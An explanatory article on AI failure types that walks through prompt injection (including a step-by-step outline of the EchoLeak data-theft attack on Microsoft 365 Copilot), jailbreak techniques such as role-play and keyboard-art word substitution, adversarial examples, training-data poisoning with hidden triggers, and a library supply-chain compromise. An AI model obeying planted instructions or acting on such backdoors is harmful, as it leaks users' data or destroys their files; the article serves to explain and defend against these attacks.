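# Three classes of AI safety failure: attacks, programming errors and misread instructions

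## The three classes and where they come from

An AI system can do damage because somebody attacks it, because its software contains a mistake, or because it follows an instruction in a way the person who gave it did not intend. *Rise of Concerns about AI* (Dietterich and Horvitz, 2015), a short article in *Communications of the ACM*, discusses all three causes together. Researchers now study each with its own methods, although the three can look exactly alike to the person harmed.

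Suppose an office worker has an AI assistant that can open, move and delete files on her computer. The report she is writing is in a folder called "drafts", and last year's leftover files are in a folder called "old drafts". She types "delete the old drafts", and a minute later the current report is gone.

It may have been deleted because of a document that a stranger emailed her last week. The document contains an instruction, in white text on a white page, for any AI assistant to empty the folder "drafts". When the assistant opens the document while sorting the files, the hidden instruction enters the model's input along with her request, and the model follows the hidden instruction. This is an adversarial compromise, a failure that someone causes on purpose by manipulating a system's inputs, training data, model files or supporting software. Security researchers use the term "prompt injection"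 for planting instructions in material that a model reads.

The deletion could also have happened without a stranger. Suppose the model correctly asked to delete the folder "old drafts", but the code that passes such requests to the operating system was written by a programmer who forgot that folder names can contain spaces. The code splits the name in two and tries to delete "old" and "drafts" separately. No folder called "old" exists, so only "drafts" is deleted. This is a software-style fault, which is a mistake in code, data handling or configuration that makes a learned system behave differently from what its builders designed.

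In the remaining case, nobody attacked the system and the code worked. The user meant a folder named "old drafts", but the assistant took the words as a description and deleted every draft that nobody had opened for two weeks. She had been on holiday for three weeks, so even drafts she was working on just before she left could count as old. This is a misread instruction because the system acted on a reading that the user did not intend.

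The same report is lost in each case, but the fixes have little in common. Handling spaces correctly fixes the bug but doesn't protect the assistant from the stranger's sentence, and filtering out planted sentences doesn't help when a request has two readings. Evidence of the attack is in the text of the emailed document, evidence of the bug is in the log of commands that reached the operating system, and evidence of the misreading is in the difference between what the worker typed and what she says she meant. Real incidents can have more than one of these causes.

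### Models, training and agents

Such an assistant is built around a model, a very large mathematical function that takes in text and outputs text. The numbers inside that function, called weights, determine which outputs are likely to follow a given input. A language model typically has billions of them. A training program sets the weights, rather than a person entering them by hand. It feeds the model an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, calculates for each weight whether a slightly higher or lower value would have reduced the error, and adjusts all the weights slightly in those directions. It repeats this for each example in an enormous collection.

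Reinforcement learning is a way to train a system on tasks where developers have no correct output to compare with. The system tries something, and a program, a person or another model gives the result a numerical score, called the reward. Training then adjusts the system's weights so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. If a developer rewards a file-tidying assistant for the number of files it removes, training will strengthen whatever behaviour removes the most files, whether or not the developer wanted that behaviour.

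The prompt is the text that the model receives when somebody uses it. It can include the user's request, standing instructions from the developer, and any document or web page that the surrounding software adds. Because all of this reaches the model as text, a sentence in a stranger's document can work as a command. An agent is an AI model that takes actions through tools such as a file system, browser or email account. The model itself only produces output. When that output is formatted as a request to a tool, ordinary software carries out the request and adds the result to the prompt for the next step. The bug with the spaces was in that software.

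When a conventional program deletes a file, a colleague can find the line a programmer wrote to make that happen. The assistant, however, treats "old" as meaning unopened for two weeks because of its weights, and reading the source code will not reveal that rule. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University describes machine learning as computers learning patterns and forming associations from data. It adds that modern machine learning, unlike the usual mathematical tools of engineering, comes with no safety guarantees.

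Dietterich (2017), in *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence*, gives one reason why such guarantees are hard to get. He compresses the theory of machine learning into a rough proportion:

error rate ∝ model complexity ÷ amount of training data

A model of every aspect of the world would be so complex that keeping its error rate low would take an extremely large amount of data. Dietterich concludes that every AI system will have to act without a complete and correct model of the world. In an example he borrows from older AI research, a car needs fuel and a charged battery to start, but the list of conditions is endless, and few people would think to add that there must be no potato in the tail pipe.

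People still write ordinary code for AI systems, including the training program, the code that prepares the data and the tools that an agent uses. FedScoop, a trade publication on government technology, reported that Dietterich told a conference audience, "Smart software is first of all, software," and then mentioned bugs and cyberattacks.

### The 2015 viewpoint

Dietterich, a professor at Oregon State University, was president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) in 2015. Horvitz, who ran Microsoft's research laboratory in Redmond, had held the post before him. Public discussion at the time was about superintelligence, machines so much more capable than people that they might escape control. In January, while AAAI was meeting in Austin, Texas, the two published a first version of their reply, *Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2015), on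 the Computing Community Consortium's blog. It named three risks: programming errors, cyberattacks and the "Sorcerer's Apprentice". It also placed AI doomsday scenarios in "the realm of science fiction". The October article does not include that statement. In it, Dietterich and Horvitz urge computer scientists to keep investigating loss of control, even if they judge the risk very small and far off. They also add two classes, shared autonomy (in which a person and a machine hand control back and forth, as a pilot and autopilot do) and the effects of automation on jobs and wealth.

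Dietterich and Horvitz note that bugs in ordinary software have already led to very costly outcomes and deaths. They want AI systems to be tested and validated as carefully as autopilots and spacecraft. They see two difficulties that are greater for AI than for autopilots: guaranteeing that a system built by machine learning behaves properly, and getting good behaviour in situations that nobody foresaw. They propose a monitor, a separate process that continually checks the system's actions against the designer's core intentions and intervenes or raises an alarm when the two diverge. They point to existing work on checking programs while they run, some of it on robots.

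The paper says that AI is as vulnerable to cyberattacks as any other software, and then describes the openings that AI adds. An attacker could manipulate the training data or alter the preferences and trade-offs that developers have encoded in a system. Neither example covers the stranger's hidden sentence, which changes no training data and no stored preference. In 2015 few people had an assistant that read their mail and deleted their files. The paper's proposed defences rely partly on AI itself, with machine learning to identify the fingerprints of malicious software and monitors to detect abnormal internal behaviour. The paper also says that nobody should put AI in control of high-stakes decisions before being confident that it can survive a large-scale attack.

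In the "Sorcerer's Apprentice", a young magician enchants a broom to fetch water and cannot make it stop. Kuipers, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, used the Disney version to make a similar point in a Fortune (2017) report on his warnings about robots. He said programmers may fail to consider all the choices open to a machine that pursues a goal they gave it. Dietterich and Horvitz's own example is a passenger who tells a self-driving car to get to the airport as quickly as possible. The car might drive at 125 miles an hour (300 in the January version) and endanger everyone in its way. They describe such cases as failures by people to instruct the system correctly, but they expect the system to provide most of the remedy. It must reason about what people intend, judge whether most people would find the requested behaviour normal or reasonable, and know when to stop and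 "ask for directions". In *Artificial intelligence is raising concerns*, an article for Microsoft Research on the viewpoint, Linn instead uses the term "unintended behaviors", which is looser because the bug with the spaces also produces behaviour that nobody intended.

The January version also linked the three risks by proposing that a system should watch itself for abnormal internal behaviour, which might signal a bug, a cyberattack or a failure in its understanding. The forum post *(misleading title removed)*, written in response to that version, calls both halves of the programme hopelessly beyond the state of the art, on the grounds that AI lacked the common sense to recognise a reasonable request and was notoriously bad at noticing when it had lost track. The point about common sense was fair in 2015 but has weakened, because a current language model will usually recognise that an airport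 passenger does not want to run anybody over. "Delete the old drafts" is harder, since both readings are reasonable and common sense alone is not enough to choose between them.

### Other ways of dividing failures

Other schemes classify failures differently. The oldest considered here comes from Peter Neumann's *Computer-Related Risks* (1994), written before machine learning was an everyday product. *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures* (Scott and Yampolskiy, 2019) reproduces his list of ten sources of trouble, which runs from mistaken requirements to natural causes. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019), from Microsoft and Harvard, divides failures by whether an adversary caused them and lists 11 intentional and 6 unintentional kinds. A 2018 blog post by Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini of DeepMind used three headings: specification,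 robustness and assurance. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), also from Google DeepMind, groups risks by the kind of countermeasure they call for, into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. Structural risks are harms that arise from the interaction of many people, organisations or systems and that changing any one of them would not have prevented.

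| Scheme | Adversarial compromise | Software-style fault | Misread instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neumann, 1994 | Wilful system misuse | Software implementation; also system design and faulty upgrades | Mistaken requirements, or inadvertent mistakes in use |
| Siva Kumar and colleagues, 2019 | The 11 intentional failures | No entry of its own | Nearest: reward hacking and side effects |
| DeepMind, 2018 | Robustness | No heading of its own | Specification |
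| Shah and colleagues, 2025 | Misuse, loosely | Mistakes, loosely | Mistakes, or misalignment if the system "knows" |

Attacks are the easiest to place. Siva Kumar and colleagues give the most detailed list, and in 7 of their 11 kinds the attacker violates no traditional notion of access or authorisation. The attacker sends the system an input, as any customer might, and its content causes the harm. The stranger who emailed the document didn't break into anything either. Under DeepMind's headings, attacks belong under robustness, which CSET defines as staying within safe limits even in unfamiliar settings. A year earlier, *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) listed robustness to adversaries among its safety problems. Attacks fit the 2025 scheme less well, because Shah and colleagues define misuse as a user intentionally instructing the system to cause harm, whereas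 the office worker was both the user and the victim.

Neumann's list had an obvious place for programming errors, but the schemes made for AI have almost no place for them. Siva Kumar and colleagues define an unintentional failure as one in which the system produces "a formally correct but completely unsafe outcome", which excludes code that is simply incorrect. Bugs appear only in the last of their 11 kinds of intentional failure, where an attacker exploits one in software that the system depends on. The closest category in the 2018 scheme is assurance, but it refers to people's ability to analyse and understand a system, which helps them find bugs but is not a type of failure. Shah and colleagues define a mistake as harm that the system caused without knowing that its outputs would have that effect. Their example is an agent that overloads a power line because it does not know that the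 line needs maintenance. The agent lacks information, but its code may have no errors. They leave mistakes out of their plan because they judge that testing and other standard safety engineering can make them rare. That judgement concerns harm on the scale of humanity, and they do not estimate how often smaller errors occur, such as an assistant deleting the wrong folder.

Even Dietterich moved away from the word in his presidential address to the AAAI, published in 2017 as *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence*. The address lists five things that AI must withstand: errors by human operators, misspecified goals (again with the airport example), cyberattack, errors in the system's model of the world, and aspects of the world that the model leaves out. A bug in a file tool fits none of these. People who have to examine a system or explain an accident therefore have a good reason to keep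 the 2015 division, since using it means checking the code as well as the model.

Misread instructions are the hardest of the three classes to match to existing categories. In Neumann's terms, the airport request might be a mistaken requirement, but engineers write requirements before they build a system, while the passenger makes the request when using one. In Siva Kumar and colleagues' list, reward hacking means that a system trained by reinforcement learning exploits a mismatch between the stated reward and the true one. A side effect is damage done on the way to a goal, as when a robot rewarded only for moving a box knocks over a vase. Both resemble the airport ride, but they involve a designer's reward rather than a user's instruction. CSET likewise defines specification as conveying to a system exactly what its *designers* would like it to do. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*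 (2018), another DeepMind paper, extends the idea to users and treats learning what they intend as a way of avoiding specification problems.

Under the 2025 scheme, the deletion was a mistake if nothing in the system registered that the worker would object, and misalignment if the system knew that deleting the files went against what the developer intended. Shah and colleagues define knowing very broadly, to include even a learned "instinctive" bias, and a log of deleted files will rarely show whether the system knew. They say that their four areas can overlap and are not exhaustive. Researchers also disagree about whether a misreading is a safety failure or merely poor performance.

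Two of these publications classify the same incident differently. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from its conversations on Twitter and was producing racist messages within hours of its release. Siva Kumar and colleagues count Tay as a poisoning attack, an intentional failure in which users contaminated the material it learned from. Scott and Yampolskiy, who found Neumann's list too broad in some respects and too narrow in others, rate each failure on four scales: its consequences, the degree of human intention behind it, how preventable it was, and the stage of development at which the fault was introduced. They rate Tay's failure as accidental, preventable with some difficulty, and a fault of concept or design. The classifications differ because Siva Kumar and colleagues focus on what users did to the chatbot, while Scott and Yampolskiy focus on the people who built it to learn from those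 users.

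## How attackers compromise AI systems

The stranger who emailed the office worker needed only her address and a guess that an AI assistant would read the message, not a password or access to the assistant's code. Someone who could edit the model's training data, or publish a new version of a library the assistant depends on, could do other kinds of damage. Security researchers record such differences in a threat model, a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can change. Calling a system "secure" means little without one, since an assistant that ignores commands in strangers' emails may still misbehave because of something an attacker put in its training data.

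*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sorts attackers' goals under three headings from ordinary computer security. An attack on confidentiality, which the taxonomy calls privacy, gets information out of a system, for example by having the assistant send the worker's salary letter to the stranger. An attack on integrity makes the system do what the attacker wants instead of its intended job. An attack on availability stops other people from using the system, perhaps by sending it inputs that take a long time to process. The deleted report belongs mainly under integrity, since the assistant kept running but did the stranger's work. For systems that generate text or images, the taxonomy adds a fourth heading, misuse, for attacks that get around the developer's restrictions on the model.

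An attacker with white-box knowledge can study the whole system, including the model's design and weights. This is realistic when developers publish the weights, and testers often assume it for other models to see how a system holds up in the worst case. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about how the system works inside and can at most send inputs and see the outputs. Vassilev and colleagues call everything in between gray-box, such as knowing a model's design but not its weights. The stranger was worse off than most black-box attackers because he could not query the worker's assistant himself.

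The remaining part of a threat model is the point of access. An attacker may be able to change the inputs that a model receives in use, the examples it trains on, its weights, or the code around it. Other attackers can only ask the model questions. Vassilev and colleagues leave out attacks on the computers that an AI system runs on, which they assign to traditional cybersecurity. Anyone explaining an incident must consider those attacks too, because someone who stole the password to the assistant's server could delete the same report.

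### Adversarial examples

Inputs are usually the easiest part of an AI system for an outsider to change. An adversarial example is an input with a small, deliberate change that makes a model get it wrong. Researchers had demonstrated such inputs for simple spam filters by 2004. According to Vassilev and colleagues, two teams independently worked out in 2013 how to compute them for neural networks, the kind of model behind modern image recognition and language models. People could not tell some of the altered pictures from the originals.

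Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a method that needs only one step, the fast gradient sign method:

x' = x + ε · sign(∇L)

Here x is the original input as a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and x' is the altered version. L is the loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. Its gradient, ∇L, has one entry for each number in the input, which is positive if raising that number slightly would increase the error and negative if it would reduce it. The sign function keeps only the plus or minus sign of each entry, and ε (epsilon) sets the size of the change. Every pixel's brightness changes by the same small amount, in whichever direction increases the error. Training uses a similar calculation to adjust the weights and reduce the error, while the attacker keeps the weights fixed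 and changes the input to increase it.

A simple spam filter shows why tiny changes can have a large effect. Suppose the filter measures 1,000 features of a message, multiplies each by a weight and adds up the results. It blocks the message if the total score is above zero. Each weight is either +0.1 or −0.1. An attacker who wants the filter to block a harmless message raises every feature that has a positive weight by 0.01 and lowers every feature that has a negative weight by 0.01. Each change adds 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 to the score, and together they add

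1,000 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 1.0

Changing each of the message's 1,000 features by no more than 0.01 raises its score from −0.4 to +0.6, so the filter blocks it. Goodfellow and colleagues write the change in score as ε·m·n, where ε is the size of the change to each input, m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of inputs. With 10,000 inputs and the same average weight, the score would move by 10. Random changes of the same size have much less effect because most of them cancel out. If the direction of each of the 1,000 changes were random, the score would typically move by only about 0.03. A model can therefore handle random camera noise well and still fail when an attacker chooses the direction in which to change each pixel.

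Goodfellow and colleagues tried the method on images of handwritten digits. A simple model that told 3s from 7s misclassified 1.6% of ordinary images and 99% of altered ones. The changes, up to a quarter of the full brightness range for each pixel, were visible, but people can still read such digits. A neural network that had to recognise all ten digits got 89.4% of the altered images wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6%, so a user who relied on its confidence to spot errors would have had no warning. They also changed the label that GoogLeNet, an image-recognition network, gave a photograph by altering its pixels by about the smallest brightness step in an ordinary image file.

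Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like the spam filter, whose output rises or falls in a straight line as the input changes. The argument is exact for the spam filter but doubtful for large networks. Many of these divide the space of possible inputs into regions and behave linearly only within each one, so the explanation holds only if the original and altered images lie in the same region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports instead that the two images lay in different regions, and that the network's output changed slope more often along the path between them than along a path in a random direction. The method still produces adversarial examples. Vassilev and colleagues mention another possible explanation, that models rely on patterns in images that people do not use or notice.

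Calculating the gradient requires the model's weights, but attackers can find adversarial examples without them. If the system returns a confidence score, they can change the input slightly, see how the score moves and estimate the gradient from many such trials. If it returns only a label, they can search for the point where the label changes. According to Vassilev and colleagues, recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Attackers can also train a substitute model, calculate adversarial examples for it and try them on the target. This often works because different models tend to make the same mistakes, so keeping the weights secret is not enough protection.

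Some adversarial examples also work outside a computer. Researchers have fooled face recognition with specially printed spectacle frames and a road-sign classifier with black and white stickers on the signs. Criminals seem to use cruder methods. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial detector for phishing pages, which are fake web pages that collect passwords. The researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 pages that the detector's image classifier had marked as uncertain. Attackers had made them by cropping, masking or blurring images. According to US prosecutors, a New Jersey man used wigs to get fake driving licences past a face-recognition service in a $2.5 million unemployment fraud. These cases suggest that testers should try simple disguises as well as calculated ones.

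### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

Text is harder to alter in this way because a word can't be changed by a tiny amount. But a language model follows instructions in ordinary language, so an attacker can target it by writing instructions.

In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker. Developers train chatbots to refuse certain requests, such as for help with a crime, and the user looks for a wording that gets an answer anyway. In one well-known method, users asked ChatGPT to play a character who had no rules. Another method replaced a forbidden word with a picture of it made from keyboard characters, and the chatbot gave information it would have withheld if the word had been typed normally.

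In a prompt injection, such as the stranger's hidden command, the attacker is a third party and the user is often the victim. Some security researchers instead call a jailbreak a "direct" prompt injection and the stranger's method an "indirect" one, and *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) includes a jailbreak among its examples of prompt injection. After an incident, the distinction affects where to look for evidence, because a jailbreak is in the user's own messages, while an injection is in an email, web page or file that the user may never have opened. It also affects how to respond, since closing the user's account could stop a jailbreaker but would punish the victim of an injection.

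Planted commands were a problem long before language models. A website might build a database command by inserting whatever a visitor typed in the "name" box. If the visitor types a piece of a database command instead of a name, the database may carry it out. The standard description of this weakness, reproduced in stack.watch's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025), is that software treats some of its input as data and some as control without verifying that this is correct. For databases, programmers can guard against this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never runs the text.

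A language model receives instructions and data together, as a single sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). The software around the model can add markers to show where a document begins and ends, and developers can train the model to ignore commands between those markers. But the markers are tokens too, and the model respects them only because it learned to. No code forces it to, so an attacker needs to find only one wording that makes the model disregard them. Reddy and Gujral add that natural language is too free in form for the strict checks that programmers use on other kinds of input.

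Removing all instructions from documents would not solve the problem either, because ordinary correspondence is full of them. The assistant should treat "Please send the budget to Anna by Friday" as information if the worker has asked for a summary of her mail, but as a task if she has asked it to deal with whatever her manager wants. A filter applied only to the sentence cannot distinguish these cases.

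### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at the security company Aim Security found a way to steal data through Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their email, files and chats. They named it EchoLeak. Microsoft and the wider security community track it as CVE-2025-32711, a number in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. The attacker in this threat model wants an organisation's confidential information, has no account there and can only send an email. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, describes how the team built the attack. In outline, it works like this:

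1. The attacker sends an email that looks like normal business correspondence. It contains instructions for the AI, but they read as if they were for the human recipient and never mention an AI. Microsoft's filter for prompt injections lets the email through.
2. Later, the employee asks Copilot a question about her work. Copilot searches for relevant material, finds the attacker's email along with internal documents, and puts all of it in the model's prompt.
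3. The model follows the instructions in the email. It picks out sensitive information from the prompt and writes it into the web address of an image in its answer. Copilot normally removed outside links from answers, but it did not recognise every way of writing one.
4. The employee's browser automatically tries to load the image and so sends out the address, with the information inside it. Microsoft allowed images only from approved sites, but one of those was a Microsoft service that would fetch pages from elsewhere, and it passed the request on to the attacker.

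The employee never has to open the email or click a link, which is why researchers call the attack "zero-click". She does have to ask Copilot a question that leads it to retrieve the email. To make this more likely, the researchers wrote a long email with sections on many common office topics. They also included an instruction telling the recipient not to mention the email, so that Copilot's answer would not list it as a source. The employee might see only a broken image. An investigator with only her chat history could easily miss the cause and would need a record of what Copilot had retrieved.

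Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation" (LLM stands for large language model), meaning that instructions from an untrusted source make a model use trusted data without the user's consent. Copilot had access to company files that the stranger could not read, and it followed the stranger's instructions. Steps 3 and 4 also relied on more familiar weaknesses, an incomplete filter and an overly broad approved list. If either had worked as Microsoft intended, the planted instructions could have reached the model without any information leaving the company automatically.

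Microsoft fixed the problem on its own servers in May 2025, and it became public on 11 June. Microsoft confirmed that no customers were affected, according to Ravia, and the vulnerability record at GCVE (2025) lists no exploitation. Severity ratings differ. *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, gives a score of 9.3 out of 10 (critical). Aqua Security's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) gives the US National Vulnerability Database's score of 7.5 (high).

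Reddy and Gujral describe EchoLeak as the first known case in which somebody used a prompt injection to take data from an AI product in real use. This claim needs qualifying, because the only people known to have carried out the attack were researchers whose company was also developing protection against such attacks. The method was also not entirely new. Simon Willison says in a blog post that similar attacks had already turned up in a dozen products. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier flaw in Copilot, the product EchoLeak targeted, which was reported to Microsoft in February 2024. A planted email made Copilot collect information from the user's inbox and hide it in a link. That attack worked only if the user clicked the link, and EchoLeak's main advance was to remove that step.

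Willison calls the combination that makes this kind of theft possible the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to text from an attacker, and some way to send information out. Anyone about to approve an AI assistant can use it as a quick check, but it covers only theft. The stranger who had the office worker's report deleted needed only an assistant that read his text and had permission to delete files, even if it had no way to send information out.

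### Injections on the public web

EchoLeak shows what skilled researchers could do, but not how often criminals try similar attacks. *AI threats in the wild* (Google, 2026) describes a search for planted instructions in Common Crawl, a public archive that saves two to three billion web pages each month. Google's researchers first searched for phrases common in prompt injections. A Gemini model then judged whether the text was suspiciously out of place on the page, and people checked the results. The extra steps were necessary because most of the matching text was harmless, much of it in articles about prompt injection.

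Many of the real injections were pranks, such as invisible text telling an AI to change its tone. Some website owners asked for better summaries of their pages, and others wanted AI assistants to recommend their business over competitors. One site tried to keep AI agents away by sending them to a page that never finishes loading, which is a small attack on availability. Google also found a few attempts to steal data and a number of pages with commands to delete all the files on the user's machine. The deletion commands resemble the attack on the office worker, although Google thought the example it showed was unlikely to work. Most of the injections seemed to come from individuals running experiments or playing pranks. Google did not find many advanced attacks, such as copies of the data-theft methods that security researchers published in 2025.

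The number of malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google does not give the starting number, so the percentage does not show how common they are, and if that number was small, a few busy authors could account for the rise. The search probably missed attacks with unusual wording, and the archive leaves out private email, where EchoLeak would have arrived, and most social media. The survey is good evidence that people are attempting these attacks but weak evidence of how much harm they do, because it does not show whether any AI system obeyed the injections.

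The security company Forcepoint did a similar search. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that neither company found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. But Forcepoint saw the same templates on several websites, which it took as a sign of organised tools rather than isolated experiments. Google expects attacks to increase in number and quality because AI systems can now do more for an attacker who takes control of them, and because attackers are using AI agents to automate their work.

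### Poisoned training data

An attacker can also act before anybody uses the model. Data poisoning means placing chosen examples in training data to change what the model learns. The attacker may want to make the model worse at everything or cause a mistake about one person or product. A backdoor is behaviour planted in a model that appears only when a chosen trigger is present, such as an odd phrase in the prompt. A developer who tests the model without the trigger will not see it.

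Developers of language models collect much of their training text from the public web, where anybody can publish. The amount of text long seemed to offer some protection. Earlier experiments assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of it, such as 0.1%. At that rate, an attacker would need about 155,000 documents of the length used in the study below for a model trained on 260 billion tokens, and still more for a larger model.

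*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained language models from scratch in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion weights. They gave larger models more text, as developers do in practice. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each poisoned document contained a piece of ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens. These documents were meant to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise. The team also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice the usual amount of text. They trained three models for each combination, 72 in all.

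They compared the perplexity of each model's output with and without the trigger. Perplexity is low for predictable text and high for gibberish, and they counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised it by more than 50. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, and by the end of training the rise was over 200. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and only 0.00016% for the largest, which was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text. The backdoor also appeared at a similar stage of training in models of different sizes, after a similar number of poisoned documents. The attack's success therefore depended on the number of poisoned documents and very little on their share of the training data.

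One possible reason is that ordinary documents do not contain the trigger, so training on more of them does little directly to weaken the model's response to it. Souly and colleagues also note that larger models can learn from fewer examples, which may make up for any dilution. But in a separate experiment, the team taught a half-trained model with 6.9 billion weights to switch from English to German after a trigger, then continued training it on clean text only. The backdoor slowly became less reliable, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned examples.

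They found much the same pattern in fine-tuning, a later and smaller round of training that turns a model into an assistant. They trained an 8-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama to refuse harmful requests unless certain trigger words followed. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly affected the attack's success. The number of poisoned examples also determined the attack's success when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service. The resulting backdoor is in effect a jailbreak prepared in advance for anyone who knows the trigger. The models kept refusing harmful requests when the trigger was missing, and in most cases when a similar phrase replaced it. Their scores on standard tests of ability barely changed.

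The experiments strongly support measuring the threat by the number of poisoned documents instead of their percentage of the training data, at least for simple behaviour in models of up to 13 billion weights. The danger to a finished product is less clear. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted in the first round of training would survive the safety training that developers add later, and they describe earlier findings on this as inconclusive. They also don't know whether a more complex behaviour, such as making an agent delete files in a certain situation, would need more documents. Attackers may have less trouble getting the documents into the training data. Souly and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, which would be about 0.27% of one widely used collection of training text. That share is more than a thousand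 times larger than the share the 250 documents made up in the largest model's training set.

### The software supply chain

Most organisations build AI systems using models, libraries and tools downloaded from others. An attacker who changes any of these can reach everybody who installs the altered version. A model file may contain a backdoor in its weights or malicious code that runs when somebody opens the file. Altering a library can be just as useful to an attacker.

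LiteLLM is a free Python library that lets a program send requests to language models from many companies through a single interface. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of it, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, on PyPI, the public site from which most Python programmers install packages. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the added code appeared to search the user's computer for passwords, keys and cloud credentials, encrypt them and send them to an address that looked like one of LiteLLM's own but did not belong to the company.

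The attackers probably got in through a security tool. Dholakia and Jaff (2026) explain in *Security Townhall Updates* what they and their colleagues at LiteLLM believe happened. The company's automated system for testing and releasing software ran Trivy, a program that scans code for vulnerabilities. LiteLLM had not pinned Trivy to a version that somebody had checked, so when a compromised version arrived, the system ran it. All the steps shared one environment, so Trivy had access to the long-lived credentials stored there for publishing new releases. The attackers could then upload their own versions directly to PyPI.

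LiteLLM's source code on GitHub stayed clean throughout, so a careful review would have found nothing. Google's open-source security team also names the Trivy scan as the cause, in a note in OSV's *MAL-2026-2144*, an entry in a public database of malicious packages. The team says the scan ran in a GitHub workflow, whereas Dholakia and Jaff say that everything ran on a different service, CircleCI.

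The first outsiders to report the attack noticed it by accident. Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon* says that the code in version 1.82.8 kept starting new copies of itself until it crashed a computer at FutureSearch, a small AI company. Without that bug, the attackers might have collected passwords for much longer.

Accounts differ on how long the packages were available. LiteLLM says PyPI blocked them after about 40 minutes. Integrity360 puts the block at 13:38 UTC, almost three hours after the first upload at 10:39. A running update in FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) added the warning about version 1.82.7 only at 12:30. LiteLLM advises that anyone who installed or upgraded the package between 10:39 and 16:00 may be affected. Organisations checking their records should use this longer period, because missing a stolen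 password would be much worse than reviewing a few extra hours of logs.

Pinning also protected people who used LiteLLM's official container, which pins its packages and so did not include the malicious versions. People who installed the latest LiteLLM from PyPI that day could have received a malicious version. So could people who never chose to install LiteLLM, because other packages, including some tools for building AI agents, install it automatically. To find out whether an AI system was affected, an investigator therefore has to check every package it installed, including those installed automatically by other packages.

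This attack did not require any model to misbehave, and the same method would have worked against a library for processing invoices. It is an example of what Dietterich and Horvitz meant in 2015 when they described AI as vulnerable to the same cyberattacks as other software. Someone responsible for an AI system would not have discovered the theft by testing the model.

### Attacks that only ask questions

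Some attackers change nothing and learn what they want from a model's answers. In model extraction, they send many queries and use the replies to learn about the model's design or weights, or to train a copy. They can also use a good copy to prepare adversarial examples against the original. In membership inference, attackers try to find out whether a particular record was in the training data. They often rely on the fact that models tend to be more confident about examples they were trained on. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with a certain disease, showing that a person's record was in the training data reveals the diagnosis.

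## Testing whether a system withstands attack

An organisation about to connect the office worker's assistant to everybody's mail will want to know whether a stranger could take control of it. With enough tries, somebody usually can, so a test is more useful if it measures how often attacks work and how much effort they take. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts, or of test scenarios, in which an attack reaches its goal. A tester can obtain one in five steps:

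1. Write down the threat model. For the assistant, the attacker might be a stranger who can send email, wants files deleted and never sees the assistant's replies.
2. Choose the scenarios. Each needs a task from the user, a place where the attacker can put text, and something the attacker wants the assistant to do.
3. Set the attacker's budget, meaning the number of tries at each scenario, the people or AI models that write the attacks, and what they learn from a failed try.
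4. Define success in a way that a program can check, such as whether the folder "drafts" still exists at the end.
5. Run the attacks and report the rate together with the budget.

The result applies only to the threat model in step 1, and the choice of scenarios can change the attack success rate a lot. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) sorted agents' tasks by how much the user left open. They attacked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, with no added defence. The attack succeeded in 87.5% of cases when the user let outside material decide what to do, for example by asking the agent to complete a to-do list on a web page. The rates were 63.9% and 43.3% for two groups of more precise requests. Testing only precise requests would make the assistant look safer than it will be in an office where people make less precise ones.

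The tester also needs to run the same attacks with the defence switched off. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) found that no attack succeeded in their calendar and email tasks, with or without a defence. The small model they used answered the user's question and ignored the planted instructions. Without the comparison, the defence would have appeared to block attacks that did not work anyway. Testers should also report how many ordinary tasks the system still completes, because an assistant that refuses every request would resist every attack.

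### Why fixed attack strings mislead

The easiest test is to replay a list of known attacks. AgentDojo, a public set of simulated banking, travel and office tasks for agents, includes ready-made prompt injections, and many developers have measured their defences against them. But those attacks are older than most of the defences, so a developer may have unintentionally fitted a defence to their wording. A real attacker can see which attacks failed and write different ones.

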